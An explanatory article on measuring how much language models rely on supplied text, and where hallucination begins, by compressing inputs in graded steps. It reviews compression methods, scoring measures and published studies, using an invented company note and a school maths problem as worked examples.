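# Measuring language model reliance on context and the onset of hallucination by compressing the input in steps

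## What does removing text from a model's input measure?

A language model can answer a question from its context, the text a user supplies with the question, or from parametric knowledge, which is what the model retained from training. An evaluator who sees only the answer cannot tell which source the model used. To find out, the evaluator can use graded compression, which means asking the same question several times with less of the text each time and recording how the answers change. Some evaluators also use this method to look for the point at which a model begins to hallucinate, that is, to present false or unsupported claims as fact.

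Take a five-sentence note about an invented company:

> Tarnvale makes tide gauges for small harbours. Oda Merrick founded the company in 1987. Tarnvale moved its factory to Grimsby in 2004. It employs 140 people. Its largest customer is a ferry operator.

The question is "In which year did Tarnvale move its factory?", and only the third sentence of the note answers it. Given the full note, a competent model replies "2004". If the evaluator cuts the last two sentences, the answer is still there and the reply should not change. Cutting the third and fourth sentences instead removes the same amount of text, but also removes the answer. Without the note, the model has no information about the move, because Tarnvale does not exist and no training text describes it.

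The compression level, c, expresses how much text the evaluator has removed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, define it as

c = 1 − (length of the compressed text ÷ length of the original text).

If the five sentences are treated as equal in length, cutting two of them gives c = 0.4. The scale runs from c = 0 for the full text to c = 1 for no text. Some studies report the share of text kept rather than the share removed, so their figures are converted to this scale below.

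With a single question, the score drops in one step, because the answer is either present or absent. To get a curve, the evaluator writes five questions, one for each sentence, and removes sentences at random. Lucky guesses aside, a model can answer at most the questions whose sentences remain. Its accuracy falls from 1.0 at c = 0 to 0.8 at c = 0.2, 0.6 at c = 0.4, and so on down to zero. The plot of score against compression level is the degradation curve. The evaluator then picks a cut-off, θ, and counts any score below it as a failure. With θ = 0.70, the model passes at c = 0.2 and fails at c = 0.4, so the onset threshold, the compression level at which accuracy drops below θ, lies between the two. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025) uses θ = 0.70 and is the source of the term "hallucination onset compression".

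This calculation does not require the model to output anything false. A model that output "the note does not give this" for every question it could not answer would have the same curve, and cross the cut-off at the same place, as one that gave false answers to those questions.

### Four responses when the answer is missing

Once the sentence with the answer is removed, a model can respond in four ways that matter here. It can give the right answer from stored knowledge, which is impossible for Tarnvale but quite likely for a well-known firm. It can guess correctly. For example, a model asked whether the factory moved after 2000 has a fair chance of being right if it says "yes" without any grounds. It can abstain, by declining to answer or saying that the information is insufficient. Or it can falsely state that the factory moved in 1998. Only the last response is a hallucination, although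 a correct guess is close to one because the model had no better grounds for it.

Models often answer correctly without adequate text. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models retrieved passages, labelled whether the passages held enough information to answer each question, and sorted the replies into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations. When the passages held too little information, the leading models of the time still answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly. The researchers attribute most of this to stored knowledge, because the models also answered many of the questions with no passages. The successes also included yes/no questions, questions with only two or three candidate answers, and cases where a passage supplied one of several linked facts and the model supplied the rest. Some of the successes were labelling errors. The labels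 came from another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had matched human judgement on 93 per cent of a 115-item test set.

Guesses and stored knowledge both keep accuracy up. A more serious problem for finding where falsehoods begin is that accuracy falls whether a model abstains or hallucinates. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on short questions drawn from Wikipedia pages and supplied no text, so every result is at c = 1. Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B had similar accuracy, at 17.7 and 17.3 per cent, but Claude 3 Haiku declined 63.6 per cent of the questions and Mistral 7B declined only 7.8 per cent. The published rates imply that about 19 per cent of Claude 3 Haiku's replies were false or unverifiable, compared with about 75 per cent of Mistral 7B's. These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but any two models with similar accuracy can differ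 in the same way.

How often a model abstains rather than hallucinates also depends on its instructions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test of 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with no context supplied. Under the default prompt, three OpenAI models never abstained. When told to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so on all 100 questions and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 62. The scoring counted any answer as a hallucination, even a true one, because the model had no evidence for it. The figures therefore show how often the models answered rather than how often they were wrong.

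An instruction can also suppress stored knowledge. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was told to answer only from the context and given three true but off-topic passages with each question. It abstained on all 147 questions. With no passages, and necessarily a different instruction, it had answered 83.7 per cent correctly. An evaluator who saw only the first result might conclude that the model knew nothing about the subject.

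Hallucination may not rise steadily as an evaluator removes text. Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1 per cent of questions without the text and 52 per cent with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100 per cent without it and 18.6 per cent with it. Partial text may therefore lead to more false statements than no text. If so, a model's hallucination rate could peak when only some of the text has been removed, even if its accuracy falls with each removal.

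### Unfaithful claims and false claims

So far the meaning of "false" has been obvious, because the full note is the only source of truth about Tarnvale. A claim about a real subject can be unfaithful, meaning that it contradicts the supplied text or goes beyond it, and it can also be false about the world. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) follows common usage and calls these failures of faithfulness and failures of factuality.

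When a text is wrong, an answer can be faithful to it and still be false. Bang and colleagues imagine a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A model asked where the games took place *according to the document* replies "Paris", which is true but unfaithful to the document. The faithful answer would have been Mars. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a case on which researchers would disagree. A passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for his address answers that he is fictional and has none. A researcher who works on summaries would probably call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, but one who works on general question answering would probably not.

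They propose that evaluators state three things before calling an output a hallucination: which reference determines what is true, which part of it the model can see, and how to settle conflicts between sources. An output is then a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to the reference. A claim counts as unknown if the reference doesn't show whether it is true. Some wrong answers are not hallucinations under this definition. For example, a model that replies "Tarnvale employs 140 people" when asked about the factory move has not answered the question, but it has said nothing false.

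The scheme suits graded compression because compression changes only one of the three, the part of the note that the model can see. The full note remains the reference at every level. An evaluator who measures faithfulness against the *visible* text has less to compare with as c rises, and nothing at c = 1. At that point no claim can contradict the text, and every claim goes beyond it, including the true ones. A threshold meant to hold along the whole scale must use a reference that does not shrink, either the full text or established facts about the world.

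Bang and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the input or the model's training data, so they do not count every false claim as one. By their definition, a model trained before the 2024 Paris Olympics that names Tokyo as the most recent Summer host is out of date but has not hallucinated. The distinction is fair but hard to apply to most commercial models, because outsiders cannot inspect their training data. Tests built on compression generally score factual accuracy instead, so they count the Tokyo answer as an error.

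### Two inferences, and what each one needs

Researchers who compress a model's input in steps might use the shape of the resulting curve to infer context reliance, meaning how much the model's performance depends on the supplied text. They might also use the threshold to infer where hallucination starts. Either inference can be wrong even when the other is right, so each needs its own controls.

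Measuring reliance requires comparing the model's score with its score when it has no text. If the score stays high as text is removed, the model may already have known the answers, or the remaining text may still contain them. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tried to separate these possibilities with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. In each puzzle, the solver uses a few sentences in an unfamiliar language and their English translations to work out the rules and translate new sentences. The researchers looked for examples that were the only source of a word needed to answer a question. In a puzzle on Pali, for instance, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), which is needed for two questions. They found such an example in 46 puzzles. In the other seven, deleting any single example would still leave every needed word somewhere in the text.

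They then deleted the most damaging example from each puzzle and told three models to rely only on what remained and to write "N/A" where it was not enough. GPT-5.4's average score on the puzzles it attempted fell from 0.433 to 0.415, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 0.747 to 0.704. Small drops were to be expected, since one deletion spoils only a few of a puzzle's questions. A second set of versions had a randomly chosen example removed. Across both sets, there were 21 puzzles in which Gemini scored at least as high on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90. Across the 106 altered puzzles, deletions caused two abstentions by Gemini, none by GPT-5.4 and 21 by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's were split almost evenly between the damaging deletions and the random ones.

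Majmudar and Filatova leave open whether memory explains this result, though the puzzles had been public for up to 15 years. Their method treats each word as a single unit, so a model might rebuild a missing word from related forms elsewhere in the puzzle. Each model also attempted each version only once, so ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the improvements. The experiment does show that a steady score after a deletion is weak evidence about where the answers came from. Invented subjects such as Tarnvale remove the problem of memory, but they test the model on material unlike most of what its users will ask about.

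Inferring hallucination from the threshold requires counting false claims separately from abstentions at every compression level, including c = 0. It also requires some evidence that the shortened text keeps the original meaning. Zhang and colleagues distinguish hallucinations caused by compression removing information from those caused by it altering the meaning. For example, if the note had included the sentence "Tarnvale did not move its factory in 2003" and the compression program dropped the word "not", a model that accurately repeated the shortened note would make a false claim.

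The compression method has a large effect on how often models hallucinate. Zhang and colleagues had people check answers from three small models. On short question-answering tasks, 18 per cent of answers contained at least one hallucination when the models had the full text. At a nominal compression level of c = 0.5, the figure for the same models was 20 per cent when a program called LLMLingua chose which words to drop, and 53 per cent when the words were dropped at random. A threshold measured with one compression method therefore cannot be applied to another. Because these models already hallucinated at c = 0, the point where a curve crosses its cut-off is also not where they began to hallucinate.

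## How can a text be compressed in controlled steps?

Truncation is the simplest method. The evaluator keeps a set number of words from the start of the text and discards the rest. Anyone can repeat the cut exactly, and the remaining text is unchanged apart from a broken last sentence. But truncation selects text only by position, so even an important fact is lost early if it appears near the end.

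In deletion by word class, a program labels each word as a noun, verb, article or other class, then removes whole classes throughout the text, usually starting with those that carry the least meaning. The CAVEWOMAN experiment, covered in the next section, uses such filters. The mix of word classes in a text limits the compression levels an evaluator can reach. In the 33-word note about Tarnvale, removing every article, preposition and pronoun and the verb "is" deletes ten words, giving c = 0.30. Going further means removing adjectives and verbs. Removing even small words can affect results. When Zhang and colleagues removed single words from question-answering prompts, losing "a" lowered the models' scores, though losing "the" made almost no difference.

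Deletion by predictability uses a small language model to choose what to remove. It works on tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. The small model estimates how likely each token is, given the tokens before it, and the program converts that probability into self-information, measured in bits:

I(token) = −log₂ P(token | preceding tokens).

Selective Context, an early compression program, scores each token by how many bits of information it carries. A token with a probability of one half carries one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries ten. The program deletes the lowest-scoring tokens, on the reasoning that a reader could have guessed them (Johnson, *Compression Method Matters*, 2026).

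The LLMLingua programs build on the same idea. LLMLingua first sets how much to remove from each part of the prompt, then works through the tokens in stages, accounting for how the retained tokens depend on one another. It also tunes the small model so that its predictions resemble those of the model that will read the compressed prompt. LongLLMLingua adds the user's question to the scoring and reorders the documents. LLMLingua-2 replaces the predictability score with a classifier trained using meeting transcripts that GPT-4 had shortened. The classifier marks each token as "keep" or "discard" using the words on both sides.

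In rewriting, a language model produces a shorter version of the text in different words. The Compression-Decay Comprehension Test, for example, uses GPT-5.1 for this. The result is fluent at every compression level, but the choice of facts depends on the rewriting model, which can also add facts that are not in the original.

Learned vectors can replace readable text. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. A developer can instead train a few vectors to stand for a whole passage and feed those in directly. One such method, gisting, shortens prompts by a factor of up to 26, according to Johnson. An evaluator needs access to the model's internals to use this approach, and nobody can read the vectors to check what information they retain.

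### One note at half its length

The table shows the Tarnvale note cut from 33 words to 17, which gives c = 0.48. The question is still "In which year did Tarnvale move its factory?"

| Method | What remains | Does the answer survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Tarnvale makes tide gauges for small harbours. Oda Merrick founded the company in 1987. Tarnvale moved its | No |
| Deletion by word class | Tarnvale tide gauges harbours. Oda Merrick company 1987. Tarnvale factory Grimsby 2004. 140 people. Customer ferry operator. | In part: the year remains, but not the word "moved" |
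| Deletion by predictability | Tarnvale tide gauges harbours. Oda Merrick founded 1987. Moved factory Grimsby 2004. Employs 140. Customer ferry operator. | Yes |
| Rewriting, version A | Oda Merrick founded tide-gauge maker Tarnvale in 1987. Its factory moved to Grimsby in 2004. Staff: 140. | Yes |
| Rewriting, version B | Tarnvale, founded by Oda Merrick in 1987, makes tide gauges in Grimsby and employs 140 people there. | No |

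The predictability version is only an illustration, because the words a real program kept would depend on its scoring model. The five versions would test a model in different ways. The truncated note could lead a model to the false answer 1987, because that is the only year left and the last words are about a move. After deletion by word class, a model has to guess whether 2004 is the year the factory moved, opened or closed. Version B is the easiest to read, but it omits the answer and adds the claim that all 140 employees work in Grimsby, which the original note does not say.

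### Keeping the levels comparable

Each level should contain only material from the level before it. Otherwise a fact can vanish at c = 0.4 and return at c = 0.6, and the model's score will rise only because the answer is back in the text. Truncation always meets this requirement. Random deletion meets it only if the evaluator draws one random order and uses it for every level. With predictability scores, the evaluator can score the full text once and delete words in order of score, since rescoring at each level may restore a word dropped earlier.

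Rewriting is harder to control because every version is a new text. The evaluator can have the model rewrite each version from the previous one, but errors may then accumulate. A safer approach is to list the facts in the original, remove some at each level, and ask the model to write a text using only those that remain.

The compressor should not see the question, because it would then keep the answer while removing everything else. *EFFCOMP* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that ranks documents by their relevance to a question and copies out the sentences most useful for answering it. On 500 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 28 per cent correctly with all the retrieved documents and 45 per cent with EffComp's selection, at c = 0.98. The first figure is oddly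 low, since the much smaller Gemma-2-9B scored 34.6 per cent on the complete test set. But Zhang and colleagues also found that moderate compression improved scores on long texts, and the LLMLingua programs raised them most. Such gains are useful to someone who wants cheaper and better answers, but in a graded test they would produce a curve that rises as text disappears, mostly because distractions had been removed.

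Evaluators also need to measure the length of each compressed text, because programs often miss the requested length. When Tungsununtham and colleagues set four existing programs to shorten texts by a factor of five, the average results on six datasets ranged from a factor of 3.3 to 7.2. On the scale used here, the requested level was c = 0.80 and the actual levels ranged from 0.70 to 0.86. Two of the six programs that Zhang and colleagues compared, KiS and SCRL, have no length setting.

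The unit of measurement can change which text counts as shorter. Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, compared travel notes in their own compact notation with a list of edits in JSON, a common data format. When they counted words and punctuation marks, the notes had 56 and the edits had 115. One of OpenAI's tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, split the notes into 79 tokens and the edits into 74.

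### Recording whether the decisive fact survived

Even an accurate value of c does not reveal whether the model could still have answered. Johnson's instruction survival probability addresses this directly. It divides a prompt into segments and asks, for each one, how likely it is that all of its tokens remain after compression. If ψⱼ is that probability for segment j, and wⱼ is the segment's importance on a scale where all the weights add up to 1, then

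Ψ = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + … + wₖψₖ.

Under truncation, ψⱼ is 1 if the segment ends before the cut and 0 otherwise. Johnson's example is a prompt that opens with a general request for a Python function and gives the specific task, adding two numbers, only later. At c = 0.7, truncation leaves "Write a Python function to solve", which omits the task.

Johnson truncated 50 prompts from each of three benchmarks in this way and gave them to three models. DeepSeek-Chat wrote far more when truncation removed its instructions.

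| Benchmark | Ψ at c = 0.7, as published | DeepSeek-Chat's average output, full prompt (tokens) | Average output, c = 0.7 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short coding tasks) | 0.15 | 18 | 1,020 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.41 | 60 | 684 |
| HumanEval (code completion) | 0.72 | 25 | 131 |

The MBPP figure would have been even higher without the 1,024-token limit on each answer. GPT-4o-mini's average output across the three benchmarks rose only from 28 to 52 tokens.

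The published values of Ψ are unreliable, although they appear to predict the outcome well. Johnson assumed the weights rather than measuring them, and the HumanEval value contradicts the formula. Johnson places the decisive segment, the line that names the function and its inputs, at tokens 1 to 12, but truncation keeps only ten tokens. The segment therefore does not survive whole, and Ψ should be 0 rather than 0.72. HumanEval would then have the lowest survival of the three and the smallest increase in output, the reverse of what Johnson's theory predicts. Keeping most of a segment may often be enough, but the formula does not allow for that. The experiment also measured output length rather than falsehood. Still, it gives evaluators a good reason to compress only the context and leave the question and instructions whole, since a model may behave differently when its input is missing the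 task than when it is missing the evidence.

In the Tarnvale note, the decisive sentence runs from word 15 to word 22, so truncation keeps it whole only up to c = 0.33. If the evaluator instead removes two of the five sentences at random, it survives 60 per cent of the time. If words are deleted at random until 17 remain, the three most important ones ("moved", "factory" and "2004") all survive only about 12 per cent of the time. This helps explain why random deletion led to so many hallucinations in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

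Longer texts need a list of facts to check. Trukhina and Vashkelis call these facts commitments, meaning anything a later answer must respect, such as a budget, a rejected option or a ban on outside software. Their main measure is the share of required commitments that a reader can recover from the compressed text. They wrote shorter versions of five prompts and chat histories, each with 12 to 15 commitments. Ordinary prose summaries were 68 per cent shorter on average and kept 61 per cent of the commitments. Carefully structured summaries kept all of them but were only 24 per cent shorter. The researchers themselves chose the commitments and wrote and scored the summaries, and they describe the study as illustrative. It is stronger evidence that the measure can be applied than that structured summaries are reliable.

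An automatic check of whether the evidence survived compression needs a strict rule. HotpotQA labels the sentences that support each answer, and Tungsununtham and colleagues counted a sentence as surviving if at least half of its tokens appeared in order in the compressed text. By this rule, EffComp kept 91 per cent of the supporting sentences. The rule suits a program that copies whole sentences, but it would be too lenient for one that deletes individual words. "Tarnvale moved its factory" contains half of the decisive sentence's words, so the sentence would count as surviving even though the year is missing.

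### Equal cuts in length remove unequal amounts of information

Truncating the Tarnvale note by 11 words leaves the answer intact, but cutting one more word removes "2004". In any text, removing some words loses more information than removing others, because some are harder to predict from their neighbours. Research on learned vectors has measured this difference in predictability.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a single vector can hold. They placed one adjustable vector at the start of a language model's input, left the model unchanged, and tuned the vector until the model could reproduce a particular text from it. They then looked for the longest text the model could reproduce with at least 99 per cent of its tokens correct.

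For Llama-3.1-8B, the limit was 1,568 tokens for texts from published books but only 792 for random words. The researchers also measured cross-entropy, here the total number of bits the model needs to predict a text. The vector reduced it by about 4,866 bits for the books and 4,541 bits for the random words, a difference of only 7 per cent, although the book texts were twice as long. Fan fiction published after October 2024 gave almost the same results as the books, so memorisation does not explain why the limit was higher for books. The limit depends on how uncertain the model is about the text rather than on the text's length.

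The same experiment shows that c can be a poor measure of loss. Replacing 1,568 tokens with one vector gives c = 0.9994 by input length, but the model can reproduce almost the entire text. This is a best case, because Kuratov and colleagues tuned a new vector for every passage, and they put the usual limit for compression without loss at a factor of about ten. They also tested reproduction rather than question answering, and a model might fail to use facts in its answers that it could recite.

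An evaluator could space the compression levels in bits, using one fixed model to score the full text. This would make a dense paragraph and a repetitive one easier to compare. It would not show whether the missing bits mattered, because a surname such as "Merrick" is hard to predict, and so counts for many bits, but has no bearing on when the factory moved. The evaluator would still need to record which facts survive at each level, and a plot of accuracy against the share of decisive facts that survive may be easier to interpret than a plot of accuracy against length.

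### When the compressor introduces the error

A falsehood can be attributed to the model only if the shortened text did not lead to it. Deleting a few words can mislead a model, as with the dropped "not" in the Tarnvale note. Zhang and colleagues give an example, meant to illustrate answer length, in which a motion detector goes off if "at least one person" enters a room. A compression program shortened this to "one person". GPT-4o-mini repeated the altered condition in its answer but still reached the right conclusion.

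The study covered six compression programs, three models and 13 datasets. To measure hallucination, people checked 120 answers for each program and type of task, 40 from each model. The researchers concluded that every program increased hallucination and that lost information was the main cause, because models tend to fill the gaps in incomplete sentences with material of their own. Whether hallucination increased, however, depends on how it is counted. On questions about long texts, 33 per cent of answers contained at least one hallucination when the models had the full text, compared with 24 per cent after compression by LongLLMLingua. Over the same answers, the average share of claims that were false rose from 8 to 12 per cent, because the answers that did contain hallucinations had about twice the proportion of false claims. With only 120 answers in each group, the fall from 33 to 24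 per cent could be due to chance.

KiS, the only one of the six programs that rewrites the text, had the highest average rate of answers with a hallucination, at 32 per cent. The other five ranged from 20 to 29 per cent. KiS sets the length of its own output, so some of the gap may come from how much text it removed.

Tungsununtham and colleagues checked the compressed texts themselves for hallucinations, comparing EffComp, which only copies sentences, with two programs that write summaries, CompAct and Recomp-Abstractive. For 7,405 HotpotQA questions, three language models judged whether the original documents supported each compressed text. The researchers counted a text as hallucinated if a judge found that the originals contradicted it or did not fully support it.

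| Judge | EffComp (%) | CompAct (%) | Recomp-Abstractive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 19 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 38 | 49 | 56 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 23 | 33 | 50 |
| Average | 25 | 34 | 53 |

EffComp adds no words, so its 25 per cent cannot mean that a quarter of its texts contain invented material. Some of the figure is probably judge error, which would also explain why it varies so much between judges. Some may reflect real distortion, since a copied sentence that begins with "He" can appear to be about the wrong person once the sentence before it is removed. Either way, 25 per cent is a better baseline than zero. CompAct's rate is 9 percentage points above that baseline, and Recomp-Abstractive's is 28 points above it. All three judges ranked the programs in the same order. However, Recomp-Abstractive shortened the documents by a factor of 132, compared with about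 49 for CompAct and 40 for EffComp, so its higher rate may partly reflect the more severe compression.

An example from the same paper shows how such an error leads to a wrong answer. The documents stated that the actor Ben Stein appeared in *The Mask*, a 1994 film directed by Charles Russell. Recomp-Abstractive's summary put him in *The Shadow*, directed by Russell Mulcahy, and the model that read the summary named Mulcahy as the director. CompAct described *The Shadow* and left out *The Mask*, which led to the same wrong answer. An evaluator who checked the answers only against the original documents would record two hallucinations by the model, even though it had accurately repeated a false statement from its input in the first case. In the second case, the input lacked the evidence and the model could have abstained.

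Comparing every false answer with both the original and the compressed text shows where the error arose. If the compressed text contains the false claim, the compressor introduced the error, and it should not count towards the model's threshold. If the answer is missing from the compressed text and the model has supplied a false one, the model has hallucinated. If the correct answer is still there, the model has misread or ignored it.

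Evaluators can catch many compressor errors before testing by comparing each shortened text with the original claim by claim, paying particular attention to numbers, names and negations. A model judge can do this at scale if the evaluator also gives it sentences copied from the original to measure how often it flags errors that aren't there. Trukhina and Vashkelis propose a further test, not yet run, in which a separate model is given only the compressed text and lists its facts, and the evaluator compares that list with the facts in the original. Evaluators could measure how much of the apparent hallucination comes from the rewriting by also testing the model under test on copied sentences that match the compressed text in length and surviving facts.

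## How does falling accuracy reveal reliance on the supplied text?

The simplest measure of context reliance compares the two ends of the degradation curve: A(0), the accuracy with the full text, and A(1), the accuracy with none. The difference between them, A(0) − A(1), is the benefit of having the text. The share of that benefit retained at compression level c is

R(c) = (A(c) − A(1)) ÷ (A(0) − A(1)).

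Suppose a model scores 0.90 with the full text, 0.30 without it and 0.75 at c = 0.5. The full text raises the score by 0.60 and the compressed text raises it by 0.45, so R(0.5) = 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, which means the model keeps three quarters of the benefit with half the text.

What this says about the model depends on which facts survived. Suppose the decisive fact survives for a share s of the questions. Suppose also that the model answers those questions as well as it did with the full text, and the others as well as it did with none. Then

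A(c) = s × A(0) + (1 − s) × A(1),

and R(c) is simply s. If the facts survived for 75 per cent of the questions, ordinary reading would explain the score of 0.75. If they survived for only half, the model must have found some answers another way, perhaps by guessing or by rebuilding them from related facts. If they survived for 90 per cent, the deletions did some harm beyond removing evidence. The value of s depends on the compressor as well as on c. In *GACC-Bench* (2026), the same model scored 27.0 per cent with one compressor and 11.5 per cent with another at a nominal c = 0.95, though only the first compressor received the reader's goal.

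R is unreliable when the model already knows most of the answers. If the model scores 0.95 with the text and 0.93 without it, the text adds only 0.02. In a test of 100 questions that is two answers, so a single answer moves R by 0.5. At half compression, a score of 0.92 gives R = −0.5 and a score of 0.96 gives R = 1.5, although chance could easily produce either score. The near-ceiling scores of the Drill-Down and Fabricate Test, covered in a later section, raise a similar difficulty. An evaluator should therefore publish A(0) − A(1) next to R, and leave R out when the difference is within the margin of error. A small difference shows that the model did not need the text for those questions, but the model may still have used the text when it was available.

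The no-text score also depends on the instructions. If the evaluator tells the model to answer only from the context, the model may abstain on every question at c = 1, as the model in *In RAG We Trust?* did with off-topic passages. A(1) would then be 0, and the evaluator would credit the text for answers that the model already knew. Running the no-text test twice, once with stored knowledge allowed and once with it forbidden, shows how much the instruction changes the score.

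Scaling a score between full and absent context is an older idea. In *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022) replaced a paragraph about two Parisian bakers with between 1 and 64 trained vectors and asked a GPT-2 model to repeat the paragraph. They scaled each token's likelihood to be 1 with the original paragraph and 0 with no context. With 64 vectors, the model retained mainly the bakers' names, trade, city and love of travel. With one vector, it lost most of the paragraph, but "Frank" and "France" were still more likely than with no context.

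In a second test, Wingate and colleagues asked roughly a dozen questions and averaged the accuracy on each over 1,000 completions. Accuracy fell less for general themes, such as the couple's love of travel, than for details that appeared once. The test used a single paragraph, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence for a general rule. The scaling also shares a weakness with R when applied to single words. Grammar makes some words easy to predict without any context, so the two ends of the scale are almost equal for those words.

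### Comparing hallucination with and without evidence

An evaluator can compare false claims at the two ends of the curve instead of correct answers. Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, a paper listed for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, define their index as the fraction of a model's hallucination without evidence that disappears when it has the evidence. If H(1) is the hallucination rate without evidence and H(0) is the rate with it, this definition amounts to

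HDI = (H(1) − H(0)) ÷ H(1).

An index of 1 means that the evidence eliminated hallucination, and an index of 0 means that it made no difference.

The researchers tested four models on 119 lung cancer cases from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection. Each model handled every case under both conditions, with only the evidence in the prompt changed. If the conditions had used different cases, a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of the evidence. Gonehal and colleagues used a fifth model, GPT-4.1 mini, to judge the claims so that no model judged its own output. Two experts provided a human reference, and their agreement was 0.71 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

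When given the evidence, the models performed fairly similarly, with between 81.9 and 93.2 per cent of their claims supported. Their index values varied much more widely, from 0.336 to 0.984. To check that the choice of patients did not explain the differences, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the patients and recalculated the results. All six pairs of models remained distinguishable, with p-values of 0.009 or less after correction for multiple comparisons.

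Gonehal and colleagues argue that the index reverses the safety ranking given by an ordinary test. With the evidence, 93.2 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims were supported, against 81.9 per cent for a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Flash made unsupported claims in 64.8 per cent of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 91.5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in both comparisons, so it is hard to see why a reversed ranking would be a better guide to safety.

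A reversal can happen because the index divides by H(1). If one model's hallucination rate falls from 0.90 to 0.09 when it gets the evidence, and another's falls from 0.20 to 0.04, the first has an index of 0.90 and the second only 0.80, although the second hallucinates less under both conditions. The index is a reasonable measure of how much a model's truthfulness depends on evidence, but anyone choosing a model for a hospital would also need the two rates.

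A low index has at least two possible causes. A model may abstain when it has no evidence, which leaves little hallucination to suppress, or it may repeat the same content from memory with or without the evidence. To distinguish these, the researchers measured how similar in meaning each model's outputs were under the two conditions. GPT-5.4 mini had a low index but an overlap of only 3.2 per cent, which they attribute to abstention. A model that abstains often also has a small H(1), so a few extra false claims can change the index considerably. The index also uses only c = 0 and c = 1, so it does not measure the shape of the curve between them.

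### A test with five levels of word removal

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested the intermediate levels in a study of whether writing in clipped "caveman" language saves money. Half of the experiment deleted words from the prompts by word class, in five nested levels.

One of their examples is a school mathematics problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The question asks for her daily income at the market, which is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars. Applying the published rules by hand to the original 52-word wording gives roughly the following results, with c calculated from the number of words.

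| Level | Rule | What remains | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Keep everything | The full problem | 0 |
| L1 | Drop articles and other determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, "to" and modal verbs | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs day. She eats three breakfast morning bakes muffins her friends day four. She sells remainder farmers' market daily $2 fresh duck egg. How much dollars does she make day farmers' market? | 0.31 |
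| L2 | Keep only nouns, verbs and numbers | Janet ducks lay 16 eggs day eats three breakfast morning bakes muffins friends day four sells remainder farmers market 2 duck egg dollars does make day farmers market | 0.46 |
| L3 | Keep only nouns and numbers | Janet ducks 16 eggs day three breakfast morning muffins friends day four remainder farmers market 2 duck egg dollars day farmers market | 0.58 |
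| L4 | Keep the first 15 words of L3 | Janet ducks 16 eggs day three breakfast morning muffins friends day four remainder farmers market | 0.71 |

At L1 a careful reader can still solve the problem. L2 omits the words "How much", so there is no longer a clear question. L3 omits the verbs that distinguish eggs eaten from eggs sold, and L4 omits the price.

The researchers ran eight models on 11,465 questions from five datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), ARC-Easy (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and the science and mathematics part of the MMLU exam benchmark. Only BoolQ supplies a separate passage. In the other four, the filter mostly damages the question, so a falling score cannot show reliance on supporting text.

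In the other half of the experiment, the model received the full prompt but had to write its answer in the same clipped styles. The results for one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, show why the two halves must be considered separately.

| Dataset and what was restricted | L0 (%) | L1 (%) | L2 (%) | L4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, prompt | 77.4 | 46.8 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| BoolQ, prompt | 77.4 | 60.9 | 15.9 | 0.2 |
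| GSM8K, answer | 82.4 | 72.3 | 46.9 | 23.8 |
| BoolQ, answer | 79.4 | 85.1 | 83.2 | 85.0 |

The last two rows come from tests in which the model always had the full text. Its GSM8K score still fell from 82.4 to 46.9 per cent by L2, probably because it had less freedom to write out its working. BoolQ needs only a "yes" or "no", and its score never fell below the starting value. The GSM8K row doesn't measure reliance on the text, although without its label it would look like a typical degradation curve.

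When the filter removed words from the prompt, accuracy collapsed on both datasets. The BoolQ scores are too low for lost evidence to explain. Random guessing would get about half of the yes/no questions right, but the model scored 15.9 per cent at L2 and 0.2 per cent at L4. GPT-4o and the two Claude models in the study scored 0.0 per cent at L4. The most likely explanation is that the models had stopped giving recognisable yes/no answers. Adeyemi and colleagues used a program to extract the answer from each reply, and counted the reply as wrong if the program found none.

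The length limit on replies also fell, from 400 tokens at L0 to 300, 200, 150 and finally 20 at L4. In the prompt-filtering half, the models had no instruction to be brief. Their replies at L4 averaged 19.8 tokens, so the limit must have cut off nearly all of them. A model that began by working through Janet's eggs would have reached the limit before giving an answer. The L4 scores therefore combine the effects of a damaged prompt and a truncated reply.

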